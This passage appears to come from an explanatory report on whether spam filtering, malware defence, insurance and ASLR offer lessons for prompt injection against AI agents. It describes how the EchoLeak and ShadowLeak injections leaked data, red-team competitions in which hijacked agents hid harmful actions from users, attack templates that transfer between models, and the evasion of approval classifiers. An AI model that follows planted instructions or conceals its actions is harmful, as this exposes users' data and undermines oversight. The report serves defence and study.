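Gmail blocks more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malware, according to Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*, and stops nearly 10 million spam emails every minute. If those 10 million are 99.9 percent of the spam, about 10,000 get through each minute, or 14 million a day.

That estimate is rough because the percentage does not show how Google counts misses. A provider knows what it blocked, but it learns about a miss only when a user reports the message or a later check finds it, so a scam that nobody recognizes may never be counted. ITPro describes the figure as a share of the phishing attempts that Google "detects", which, taken literally, would exclude undetected scams. A catch rate also does not measure how much legitimate mail the filter blocks.

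Google's other claims suggest there was room to improve. In *Email scams surge over the holiday*, Google says that a new language model alone blocks 20 percent more spam than before, and that with its newer protections, users reported 35 percent fewer scams reaching their inboxes than in the same month a year earlier. A filter that already stopped 99.9 percent of all spam could not stop 20 percent more of the same mail, so the 99.9 and 20 percent figures must measure different things.

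Even a filter with a 99.9 percent success rate can leave many malicious emails for a large organization's staff to catch. HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) describes UC San Diego Health, a hospital system with about 23,000 employees that receives about 30 million emails a month. Its filter blocks half of them. At a 99.9 percent success rate, roughly 15,000 potentially malicious emails could still reach staff each month, or less than one per employee.

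### From 350 million emails to 28 orders

Kanich and colleagues measured what happens after spam goes out. They infiltrated part of the Storm botnet's control network and changed the links in spam it was already sending, so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised site. One campaign sold drugs, mostly for "male enhancement". Another told people they had received an electronic postcard and needed to install a program to see it. The real program would have added their computer to the botnet, but the researchers' version only reported that someone had run it.

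| Stage | Pharmacy campaign | Postcard campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Messages assigned to the botnet | 347.6 million | 83.7 million |
| Messages that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million |
| Visits to the website | 10,522 | 3,827 |
| Final step | 28 attempts to buy | 316 runs of the program |

The pharmacy campaign ran for 26 days and got 28 attempted orders, about one for every 12 million messages. The copied site showed an error at checkout instead of taking payment details, so some of those attempts might not have become sales. Kanich and colleagues counted each attempt as a sale and estimated revenue of $2,731.88.

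Spam filters caused part of the drop from 82.7 million messages to 10,522 visits by removing many messages before anyone saw them, so human caution can't account for all of it. The researchers could not count how many messages reached inboxes overall, but they had added test accounts to the mailing lists. In those accounts, Gmail put 0.007 percent of the pharmacy messages in the inbox, Hotmail put none there, and a commercial filter at the researchers' university let through 0.13 percent. If every recipient had had Gmail's filter, only about 24,000 messages would have reached an inbox, and people would have had to click on nearly half of them to produce 10,522 visits. Many of the visitors probably had weaker filters, and the researchers did find many small domains that seemed to have no effective defense.

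Once people reached a website, their own choices mattered more. Visitors were much more willing to run an unknown program than to spend money. One visit in twelve to the postcard site ended with someone running the program, while about one visit in 376 to the pharmacy site led to an attempted purchase. These results come from one botnet in 2008, and Kanich and colleagues warn strongly against applying their rates elsewhere.

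The human step also delays harm. Most visits to the pharmacy site came within a day of the spam, but a tenth came between a week and a month later. During the delay, a provider can move the message to the junk folder, or a browser can start blocking the site.

### When the message looks like work

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analyzes an eight-month test at UC San Diego Health in 2023. The hospital sent monthly simulated phishing emails to 19,789 employees, using ten different lures. It randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups. Anyone in four of the groups who clicked the link saw one of four kinds of anti-phishing training, while the control group saw only an error page. The hospital exempted these emails from its filters, so the results show what people do when a filter misses a phishing email.

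Training reduced the failure rate by only 1.7 percentage points on average. The lure mattered far more than the training, with 1.8 percent of recipients clicking on a message about their Outlook password and 30.8 percent clicking on one about a change to the vacation policy. In the first month, 9.7 percent of employees clicked, and by the end of the eighth month, 56 percent had clicked at least once. The hospital's compulsory annual security course made no measurable difference, since employees who had taken it recently clicked about as often as those who had taken it long before.

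Part of the explanation is that people barely looked at the training. More than half of the visits to the training pages lasted less than ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 percent of the sessions. Those who finished an interactive session were later 19 percent less likely to fail than those who left one unfinished. Ho and colleagues see some evidence that the training itself helped, but more careful people may also have been more likely to finish it.

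Click rates somewhat overstate the harm, because a victim of a password scam still has to type the password after clicking. But the attacker may need only one victim. If each employee independently has a 10 percent chance of clicking, an attacker who emails 20 of them has an 88 percent chance of getting at least one click.

The human step therefore works much better against bulk spam than against a message that looks like routine work. The injections that worry OpenAI also look like routine work. One of them, written as a follow-up on a restructuring, worked against ChatGPT in half of the test runs.

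### Attacks that need no click

Some attacks on phones already worked without this human step. A messaging app may decode an incoming image or attachment automatically, for instance to prepare a preview. If the decoding software has a serious bug, a specially made file can take over the phone before its owner opens anything. Makers of commercial spyware have used these "zero-click" attacks against iPhones. Warning people to be careful doesn't stop these attacks, so phone makers fix the bugs and reduce what the software handles automatically. Apple's optional Lockdown Mode, for people at unusual risk, blocks most types of message attachments.

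EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, brought the same problem to an AI assistant. Copilot can search an employee's email and company files to answer questions. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how an outsider could send an employee an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked a work question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with confidential material, follow the instructions and leak the material to the attacker. The attack got past several safeguards, including Microsoft's injection classifier. The employee didn't have to click a link or even open the email.

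Researchers at Aim Security built a working demonstration of EchoLeak in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft, which deployed a fix on its own servers that May. The flaw, catalogued as CVE-2025-32711, became public in June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives two severity scores for it, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue. Microsoft and the database both recorded that the flaw required no user interaction. Microsoft knew of no attack on customers, so EchoLeak is evidence that such an attack was possible, not that it caused losses.

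An earlier Copilot flaw still required the user to click a link before the attacker received anything. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes the attack, which researchers found in February 2024. A phishing email made Copilot gather sensitive information from the inbox and hide it in the link. The user had a chance to prevent the leak, but not a very good one, because the stolen data in the link was invisible.

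Removing the click can also make an attack harder to detect. In 2025 researchers demonstrated ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that worked when a user had connected it to Gmail. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains how a hidden instruction in an email could make the agent search the inbox and send what it found to the attacker. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have no record of the transfer. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August, after a report in June, and there was no sign of a campaign against real victims.

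A browser agent like the one in Atlas removes the human step more generally, because it acts in the browser, in OpenAI's words, "just as you would". The user makes one decision, to assign the task, and the agent makes the smaller ones at which a cautious person might have stopped.

### Whether the model can replace the person

Losing the user's click as a safeguard would matter less if the model resisted manipulation better than the user does. This is plausible, since only 0.2 percent of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in the tests described earlier, while even the least effective phishing lure at UC San Diego Health got clicks from 1.8 percent of staff. OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a human agent, but adds that using one will not always be feasible or affordable.

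The two rates measure different things. A click is only a first step toward harm, while a successful injection in those tests had already achieved the attacker's goal, so the comparison probably overstates the model's advantage on a single message. People also vary in their habits and suspicions, and the vacation email failed with about 70 percent of employees. Copies of a model don't vary in this way, so a wording that reliably fools one model may work in every inbox that model reads.

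An agent may also read far more mail than its user. A user might leave a thousand promotional emails unopened, while an agent told to sort the inbox processes every one. An agent that fails on a smaller share of messages than its user can still fail more often in total if it reads enough additional messages.

### Drafts and unfamiliar links

Developers have tried to restore the human step where it matters most. In Outlook, Copilot can write an email, but the user must approve the text and send it. Microsoft relies on this kind of consent where it cannot sufficiently detect or limit an attack by other means. It acknowledges that asking for consent makes the user's experience worse, but says the method can be very effective.

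A draft lets the user check a message before the agent sends it. If OpenAI's test agent had only drafted the resignation letter, the user could easily have spotted the mistake. A subtler change, such as a different account number in a long reply about an invoice, would be easier to miss. Drafts also protect only against harm that comes from sending a message. In EchoLeak, Copilot's answer itself triggered the leak, so Copilot did not need to send an email.

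OpenAI's Safe Url tries to ask for approval less often. It guards against leaks like the one through image addresses that Microsoft blocked, in which the address itself carries the secret. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes how the check works:

1. A separate crawler, with no access to users' conversations or accounts, collects addresses that are public on the web.
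2. When an agent is about to open an address automatically, the software looks for that exact address in the crawler's index.
3. If it finds a match, the agent can open the page without asking. An address that was public independently of the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets.
4. If it finds no match, the software tells the agent to try another site, or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation.

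OpenAI considered allowing only well-known websites, but many of them can redirect visitors elsewhere, and a strict list would block legitimate sites. It also worried that frequent false alarms would teach users to click through warnings. The software instead checks the full address, so it can let the agent open most public pages and warn the user only about unfamiliar links.

The remaining warnings can be hard to judge. In an example from OpenAI's help pages, a link to a car search reveals to the search company that the user lives in London. The user might want that, or an attacker might have created the link, and it could look much the same in both cases. Website owners can also ask OpenAI not to catalogue their sites, and ChatGPT then asks for confirmation of every link to those sites, including harmless ones.

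The check is meant only to prevent quiet leaks through the address itself. OpenAI does not claim that the check makes a page's contents trustworthy or stops other kinds of manipulation. An agent could still open a public page and follow a harmful instruction there.

### Approval fatigue

Coding agents provide the best evidence of what happens when software asks for permission often. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93 percent of these requests. It attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests stop paying close attention to them. By August 2026, the approval rate was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

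A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. If 97 percent of requests are safe, a perfectly careful user would approve 97 percent. The same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents before starting work, which is a better sign that they approve commands inattentively, although bad plans may be more common than bad commands.

Anthropic commissioned an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to use an AI agent in a test environment, without telling them what the experiment measured. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

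Those testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had less reason to worry about damage than developers working on their own projects. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was replacing manual approval with a system that lets the agent work longer without interruption. Even so, if people approved dangerous commands only half as often on their own computers, they would still approve more than 40 percent of them. The hospital study supports this, since people there also skipped past security pages when they had other work to do.

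Many users turn off some or all permission requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and nearly half of active command-line users have written rules that approve some commands automatically. Most of those rules are broad enough to let the agent run almost anything.

### A classifier in place of the user

Anthropic's replacement, auto mode, uses a classifier to review actions that could do serious damage. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the web pages or files that the agent has read. An injection hidden in a web page therefore cannot reach the classifier directly. It has to get the agent to propose an action that the classifier will accept. A separate detector scans incoming material for injections and warns the agent about suspicious text.

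In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, and its performance did not decline over a session. In an earlier evaluation, it missed 17 percent of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions and 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and it mistakenly blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary actions. In the 52 real cases, the agent went further than its user wanted, and there was no attacker. Anthropic says that auto mode is a clear improvement for people who had turned off all checks but arguably worse for those who review every action carefully.

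Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing firm, to try 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode. Attacks succeeded 5.83 percent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in its Codex coding tool with a similar automatic reviewer. Much of the difference came from the models themselves. Without either company's reviewer, attacks succeeded an average of 0.09 percent of the time against the Claude models and 19.03 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

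If the 720 attempts were independent, a true success rate as high as 0.4 percent could still produce the observed zero successes about one time in twenty, and ten attempts at the same scenario are not fully independent. Trajectory Labs had also developed its attacks against an older Claude model, so the test did not measure how well auto mode resists an attacker who adapts to it.

A malicious email usually does no harm until a person acts on it. A classifier that screens for prompt injection does not restore that protection, however well it performs. It replaces the person's decision with a second probabilistic defense, which may be far more consistent than a tired user but can still miss attacks.

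### The price of asking

Every confirmation gives the user another chance to stop an attack, but it also makes the agent less independent and therefore less useful. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that under the original permission system, Claude asked for approval so often that users could not start a large task and walk away. Users who stay to answer every request do much of the supervising they wanted to avoid, and after fifty requests they are probably not doing it very well.

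An agent that asks for approval less often can make each request more useful. Suppose a coding task takes 200 actions, of which five send something outside the user's computer or cannot be undone. At ten seconds per request, approving everything takes 33 minutes. If the agent asks only about the five risky actions, the user can take a minute over each and finish in five minutes. *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, recommends this division, letting an agent freely edit files that the user can restore but always requiring approval before it publishes code or posts a comment.

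This works well for a coding agent because most of its actions stay on one computer, but an agent that answers email sends something outside with almost every action. Its developer can make it save drafts for the user to review together, but the user then has to read every reply. The developer can also let it write freely to known contacts, but a hijacked agent could then send phishing links to the people most likely to trust them.

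The email precedent therefore applies best to assistants that summarize or draft and have no automatic way to send data out. It can also apply to an agent that rarely asks for approval, and only for actions its user can understand and has time to consider. It offers little support for an agent that works through an inbox overnight with permission to send, because nobody is awake to catch a malicious email the filter missed before the agent acts on it.

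## Malware detection, recovery and attacks that spread

Once someone opens an infected attachment, the malicious program (malware) runs without further human action, using that person's access to files and accounts. A scanner may still stop it. If the scanner fails, the owner can usually wipe the computer, reinstall the software and restore the files from a backup. A missed infection is therefore damaging, but recovery is possible as long as the computers don't all fail on the same day.

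### Four ways to recognize malware

The oldest kind of scanner compares each file with signatures, which are patterns of bytes from known malware. Signatures rarely match harmless files, but an attacker can avoid a match by rearranging the bytes. Heuristic rules look for suspicious features, such as code that stays encrypted until the program runs. Behavioral detection watches a running program and stops it if it does something typical of malware, such as encrypting hundreds of documents in a minute. Machine-learned detectors, much like spam filters, learn which combinations of features distinguish harmful files from harmless ones by training on large collections of both.

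Most products combine these methods and also check unfamiliar files with the vendor's servers. The online check uses the latest information and keeps some detection rules where attackers can't easily study them.

### Why every detector makes mistakes

The computer scientist Fred Cohen, in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984), proved that no program can identify every virus without error. By a virus he meant a program that infects other programs with copies of itself, which may differ from the original. His argument runs as follows:

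1. Suppose a perfect detector exists, which can examine any program and correctly determine whether it infects others.
2. An attacker writes a program that runs this detector on the program itself.
3. If the detector labels the program a virus, the program infects nothing, so the label is a false alarm.
4. If the detector labels the program harmless, the program infects other files, so the label is a miss.
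5. The detector is wrong in both cases, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

Cohen's proof shows that every detector must fail on at least one possible program, but it sets no minimum on how often detectors fail in practice. A detector could be right about every program anyone has ever downloaded and still be wrong about the one in the proof. The proof also allows a detector that makes only one kind of error. For example, a computer that runs only a short list of trusted programs will never start an unlisted virus, but it will also block a lot of harmless software.

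Cohen himself thought imperfect detectors were worth having. He pointed out that every virus can be caught by some detector, though no detector catches them all. For example, a scanner can look for a virus that always begins with the line 1234567, but an attacker who learns this can change the line to 123456. He suggested accepting some misses and false alarms to catch a large number of viruses, but warned that attackers who know a detector's threshold can stay below it.

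Cohen's proof does not directly apply to prompt injection. A model that reads a fixed text and writes a reply of limited length always finishes, so a developer could in principle run it in isolation and see what it does. The harder problem is deciding whether the user wanted the result. Cohen faced the same problem when he considered detecting viruses by their behavior, because viruses use the same system services as legitimate programs. Similarly, forwarding a tax return looks the same whether the model is helping a user who asked for it or following instructions in a stranger's email to steal it.

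### Ten thousand pieces of malware

Actual error rates can be very low. *Malware Protection Test March 2026* (2026), by the independent Austrian testing institute AV-Comparatives, ran 20 consumer products against 10,000 recent malware samples on Windows 11. The table shows five of the products.

| Product | Detected by scanning offline | Detected by scanning online | Misses after running the samples | False alarms |
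|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-Secure | 98.6% | 99.1% | 2 | 19 |
| Kaspersky | 92.1% | 97.8% | 3 | 2 |
| Microsoft | 89.2% | 98.1% | 7 | 3 |
| Panda | 56.1% | 88.2% | 83 | 54 |
| Trend Micro | 85.6% | 93.4% | 91 | 8 |

Of the 20 products, F-Secure had the fewest misses and Trend Micro had the most. Kaspersky had the fewest false alarms and Panda had the most. Panda also had a relatively high miss rate, despite its many false alarms.

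Much of the protection came after the first scan. Microsoft's product failed to recognize 10.8 percent of the samples offline, but when it could go online and monitor the samples as they ran, only 0.07 percent did lasting damage. A product also passes if it reverses all of a sample's changes within a set time.

These rates apply to common malware. The testers picked samples that were spreading widely and stopped collecting them about a month before the test, which gave vendors time to learn about them. An attacker who writes a new program for one victim and first checks it against the popular scanners will evade detection much more often. The false alarm figures are counts rather than rates, and according to AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026), several alarms on the same application count as one.

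### What limits the damage after a miss

Several other defenses reduce the harm from malware that detection misses. Code signing lets a computer check who published a program and whether anyone has altered it since, although the publisher's own systems may be infected. A sandbox restricts what a program can reach, so a malicious game on a phone can't normally read the banking app's files. Willison attributes the better record of mobile platforms to this sort of restriction. On company computers, endpoint monitoring records which programs ran, what they changed and where they connected, so investigators can trace an intrusion from one machine to the next. Backups and reinstallation then return the machines to a known state.

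All of this takes longer if nobody notices the intrusion. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on investigations during 2025 by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. Intruders stayed undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both in espionage cases and in cases involving North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities.

The median covers only intrusions that Mandiant investigated, so it leaves out those that nobody has discovered and probably most small infections that a company's own staff cleaned up. A short dwell time can also be a bad sign, because sometimes it ends when the attackers announce themselves. In ransomware cases, where criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment, the attackers revealed the intrusion 44 percent of the time.

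Intruders can cause harm in much less than two weeks. They often pass their access to a second criminal group, and the median delay before that group gets in fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Ransomware groups also look for backups and delete them before demanding payment, so Mandiant recommends keeping copies on a system that attackers can't reach from the main network.

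Reinstallation sometimes fails too. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes BRICKSTORM, malware that hides on network equipment and routinely survives restarts and standard cleanups. Intruders using it remained undetected for nearly 400 days, but the standard practice is to keep activity logs for only 90 days, so the record of how the malware arrived is gone by the time the victim finds it.

### NotPetya

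Recovery also depends on having data or systems that survive the attack. On 27 June 2017, attackers used the update system of M.E.Doc, a popular Ukrainian accounting program, to distribute malware called NotPetya. The United States and Britain later blamed the Russian military. The malware spread across company networks on its own through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched three months earlier. It also collected passwords from infected machines and used them to log in to others, so a single unpatched computer could endanger hundreds of patched ones. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but paying did not restore the data.

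The chairman of the shipping company Maersk said the following year that it had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. Maersk put its losses at up to $300 million, and the White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion.

Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that Maersk had backups of most of its servers but no backups of its domain controllers, the servers that store a network's accounts and permissions. Maersk had about 150 of these, which synchronized their data so that any one could replace another that failed. The company had not planned for losing them all at once, and NotPetya wiped every one except a controller in Ghana that a power cut had disconnected.

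An attack in March 2026 caused a similar loss without self-spreading malware. Hackers linked to Iran broke into the medical device maker Stryker and reset more than 200,000 devices in 79 countries at once, according to AV-Comparatives' *Independent Testing Shows Which Business Security Products Actually Hold Up* (2026). Order processing, production and shipping stopped for days.

Cohen warned in 1984 that if every user had identical defenses, an "ultimate virus" could beat them all, so users were better off with varied ones. Different antivirus brands don't always provide that variety. Avast, AVG and Norton share one detection engine, and in the March test, each had three misses and raised false alarms on the same nine programs. A company that installed Avast in one office and Norton in another would gain very little diversity. Another way to make machines differ is to randomize each one,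 as address randomization does.

### The same average loss in two portfolios

Suppose an insurer compares two portfolios of 1,000 companies each. In both, each company has a 1 percent chance per year of an attack that costs $100,000, so the insurer would pay an average of $1 million a year for either portfolio. In the first, the attacks are independent. In the second, all the companies use the same software, so an attack works on all of them or none.

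| | Independent attacks | Perfectly correlated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given company suffers a loss | 1% | 1% |
| Average payout per year | $1 million | $1 million |
| Typical year | About 10 claims | No claims |
| Chance of paying more than $2 million | Less than 0.2% | 1% |
| Chance of paying $100 million | Practically zero | 1% |

An insurer with $5 million in reserve could cover the independent losses almost indefinitely. The correlated losses would probably cost it nothing for years, but they would have roughly a 10 percent chance of bankrupting it within a decade. Real losses fall between these extremes.

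Recovery also differs between the two portfolios. A response firm that can rebuild ten companies' networks a year can help all ten victims in the first portfolio, but in a bad year for the second, 990 others will have to wait. The delay would push their losses above $100,000 each, so the portfolios' average losses would no longer be equal either.

The attack success rate for prompt injection is the kind of number in the first row of the table. It measures how often attacks succeed, but not whether the successes would hit one user or all users at once.

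### Cleaning up after a hijacked agent

An injection doesn't change the model, so in one respect cleanup is easier than with malware. Ending the session removes the attacker's text from the model's input. However, the text is still in the email or web page where the attacker put it, and the agent may obey it again the next time it reads it. Cohen described the same problem with viruses, since a disinfected program could catch the virus again from another program on a running system. If an agent keeps notes between sessions, an attacker can also use an injection to make the agent save the instructions in those notes.

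A thorough cleanup would remove the planted text and anything the agent had copied from it, replace every password and access token the agent could use, and restore the files it changed. Version control, which stores earlier versions of a software project, makes it easy to restore files that a coding agent changed, but it doesn't help with a hidden flaw that has already shipped to customers.

All of these steps require somebody to notice the attack and find out what the agent did. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition run by Gray Swan, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models in 41 simulated scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. In one scenario, the user asks an assistant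 to check for urgent emails, and the injection makes it mark an email about a critical contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees a normal summary and might not discover the problem until the deadline has passed.

Participants produced 8,648 successful attacks, but concealment often failed. When Claude Opus 4.5 took the harmful action, its answer passed the tests for concealment and similar criteria only about 24 percent of the time, compared with about 53 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attentive user might therefore have caught many of these attacks from the answer alone, though only after the agent had acted.

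Most agents keep a record of their actions, which could be used like endpoint monitoring on a company's computers. Dziemian and colleagues consider these logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively, but software can search them, and a company can store them where the agent can't alter them. The company's logs may not include every action, as with ShadowLeak, where the stolen data left from OpenAI's own servers.

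### How far one injection can travel

The same attack success rate can lead to very different numbers of hijacked assistants. Suppose 10,000 people use assistants built on the same model, and 0.5 percent of attack attempts succeed. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, an attacker who emails one injection to all of them will hijack about 50 assistants. Suppose instead that one injection in 200 works on everybody and the rest work on nobody. The attacker can then open an account and try injections on it until one works, which takes about 200 attempts on average. Sending only that injection hijacks all 10,000 assistants, even though the success rate in testing is still 0.5 percent.

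The evidence suggests real models are closer to the second case. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks from the competition and ran them again. Those that had succeeded against Claude and GPT models worked on the same model again at least half the time. Other users of that model would have different emails, tools and requests, so a single text wouldn't necessarily work against half of them. But some attacks also worked on different tasks. One template, which told the model it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked with minor edits in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The 63 successful attacks in this group all came from one participant.

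Attacks transfer less evenly between models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier Gray Swan competition that collected 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. The organizers selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not taken part. With one attempt per scenario, the attacks caused violations in 20 to 60 percent of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attempts, they did so in nearly 100 percent of scenarios for most models. Models from the same company tended to fail against the same attacks, and the paper warns of correlated failures across AI systems. The competition also included attacks that users typed directly into the chat, so not all of its results concern planted text.

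In the later competition, how well an attack transferred depended on which model it had beaten first.

| Attacks that first succeeded against | Success against Claude Opus 4.5 | Success against other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | At least 50% on a second run | 44–81% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

An attack that works on the strongest model is therefore likely to work on most others, while one that works only on a weak model may not spread beyond other weak ones. The top row is based on just 44 attacks. Participants could also reuse a successful attack on several models during the competition, which may have made transfer look more common.

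A newer paper, *CounterSteer* (2026), reports a lower rate. It proposes a defense that adjusts a model's internal activity, and it replayed attacks that people had written against other models. Without the defense, 7 percent succeeded. The test scenario included two warnings against following planted instructions. Removing both raised the rate to 25 percent, but either one alone kept it near 7 percent. Nearly all the successful attacks imitated the format of the conversation, for example by faking a message from the user or a command to a tool, while attacks that encoded or disguised their text almost never transferred. Many of the same attacks also worked on two unrelated models, so a small group of attacks can work on several models even when the overall transfer rate is modest.

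To cause a loss on the scale of NotPetya, an attacker would also have to get a great many agents to read the text. The attacker could use bulk email, a popular web page or widely used open-source code. Dziemian and colleagues cite research on injections that spread on their own between agents, so that the attacker would not have to reach each victim separately. The damage would still depend on what each agent was allowed to do, but a thousand hijacked assistants that can send email could leak all their users' inboxes overnight.

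### What insurers refuse to cover

Insurers have to price losses like these. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators to let them exclude AI risks from corporate policies, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. Berkley's proposal would reportedly exclude any claim arising from any use of AI. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* reports that systemic, correlated losses have become a leading concern for the industry.

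These filings are only indirect evidence about correlation, because insurers also worry about lawsuits over false statements by chatbots and have few past claims from which to calculate a premium. An insurer that has permission to use an exclusion may not apply it to every customer. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* notes that some companies now sell policies specifically for AI risks, including the start-up Armilla, working with Lloyd's of London, and the reinsurer Munich Re.

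Chubb's position is better evidence about correlation because it separates the two kinds of loss. According to the Marketing AI Institute, the insurer has agreed to cover some AI risks but not "widespread" incidents, in which one model's failure affects many clients at once. In the example of the two portfolios, Chubb would accept the first and refuse the second, even though the average loss is the same. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop for correlated AI losses too large for private insurers. The proposal is modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, which limits the nuclear industry's liability for accidents and makes reactor operators share the cost of a large one.

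NotPetya also led to a dispute over vague wording in insurance policies. The drug maker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion for the damage, and its insurers refused to pay, arguing that the policies excluded acts of war. A New Jersey appeals court ruled against the insurers in 2023. The new AI exclusions leave less room for that kind of dispute. *The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, quotes one that excludes data breaches, privacy violations and cyber incidents "caused by the use of artificial intelligence systems", even if someone else was using the AI on the policyholder's behalf. A company with that clause would probably have to bear the loss itself if an injection made its email agent leak customer records.

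## Address randomization and secrets the attacker must guess

An attack can be "widespread" in Chubb's sense because computers that run the same program share its flaws. Address space layout randomization (ASLR) makes those computers differ slightly by having the operating system place the program's parts at unpredictable positions in memory each time it starts. An attacker whose attack works on one computer must then guess a memory address to make it work on the next.

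### How a buffer overflow works

A program written in C often sets aside a fixed amount of memory, called a buffer, for incoming data. If the program copies in more data than the buffer can hold, the excess overwrites neighboring memory. That memory may include the return address, which is where the processor continues when the current function ends. An attacker who sends enough filler followed by a chosen address can make the processor jump to that address.

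Early attackers sent their own code along with the filler and jumped to it. Data Execution Prevention (DEP) blocks this by ensuring that no part of memory is both writable and executable, so the processor won't run what the attacker has just written. Attackers then began jumping to code already in memory. Every Unix program loads a standard library, libc, whose system() function runs any command it receives. The attacker needs only the function's address, which ASLR hides by shifting the whole library by a random amount.

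None of this fixes the bugs in the program. According to *Mitigating Memory-Safety Vulnerabilities*, a chapter in the textbook for Berkeley's CS 161, the only way to stop all of these attacks is to use a memory-safe language such as Java or Rust, which prevents such errors automatically. But a lot of C code is still in use, and ASLR protects it with almost no slowdown.

### The arithmetic of guessing

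If the random shift has n bits, the library can be in any of 2^n positions. The expected number of guesses needed to find it depends on whether the position changes during the attack.

Suppose it stays fixed. The attacker can cross off each wrong guess, and the right one is equally likely to come first, last or anywhere in between. The average number of tries is

(1 + 2 + … + 2^n) / 2^n = (2^n + 1) / 2 ≈ 2^(n−1).

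If the program instead picks a new position after every failure, the attacker can't rule out any positions. Each try succeeds with probability p = 1/2^n, so the attacker needs 1/p = 2^n tries on average.

Sixteen random bits give 65,536 possible positions. The attacker needs about 32,768 tries on average against a fixed layout and 65,536 against one that changes after every failure. Changing the layout therefore only doubles the work, as one more random bit would.

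An average does not show how likely an attacker is to succeed within a limited number of tries. If the layout changes after every try and each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1−p)^k. If the layout stays fixed, the chance is k divided by the number of positions, reaching 1 once the attacker has tried them all.

| Tries against 16 bits | Fixed layout | New layout after each failure |
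|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0015% | 0.0015% |
| 1,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 32,768 | 50% | 39% |
| 65,536 | 100% | 63% |
| 200,000 | 100% | 95% |

The formula applies only when attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, as guesses against a random layout are by design. Injection attempts often don't meet these conditions, so the formula predicted a much higher success rate over a hundred attempts than testers measured for Claude Opus 4.5.

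### A server that fell in 216 seconds

Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) showed in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* how little protection 16 bits of randomization can give. They attacked the Apache web server on a 32-bit Linux computer that used both ASLR and a version of DEP. That version of Apache had no known overflow, so they added one modeled on a real flaw in an Oracle add-on.

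Each probe overwrote the return address with a guess at the location of usleep(), a library function that makes a program pause. A wrong guess crashed the process handling the connection, and the connection closed immediately. The right guess kept it open for 16 seconds. ASLR had moved the library as a block, so once the attackers knew where usleep() was, they could calculate the address of system() and run their own commands.

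Apache made the search easier because the processes that handled its connections all shared one memory layout, and when one crashed, Apache replaced it with another that had the same layout. In ten trials, the attack took between 29 and 810 seconds, with an average of 216.

The search time depends heavily on the setup, as Brad pointed out on the Dailydave security mailing list in 2004. He objected that the test unrealistically favored the attacker, because Apache allowed 150 simultaneous connections and other server programs would not. But even at one try per second, the average search would take about nine hours, which is practical if nobody is watching.

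The developers of this version of ASLR suggested adding software that watches for crashes. Shacham and colleagues doubted that it would help much. An administrator could hardly diagnose the problem in 216 seconds, and a server that shut itself down after a crash would let anyone who could cause a crash take the website offline. If the software reacted only after ten crashes in a minute, the attacker could make nine guesses a minute and finish in two and a half days on average. Blocking the source of the guesses would fail against a botnet that sent each one from a different computer.

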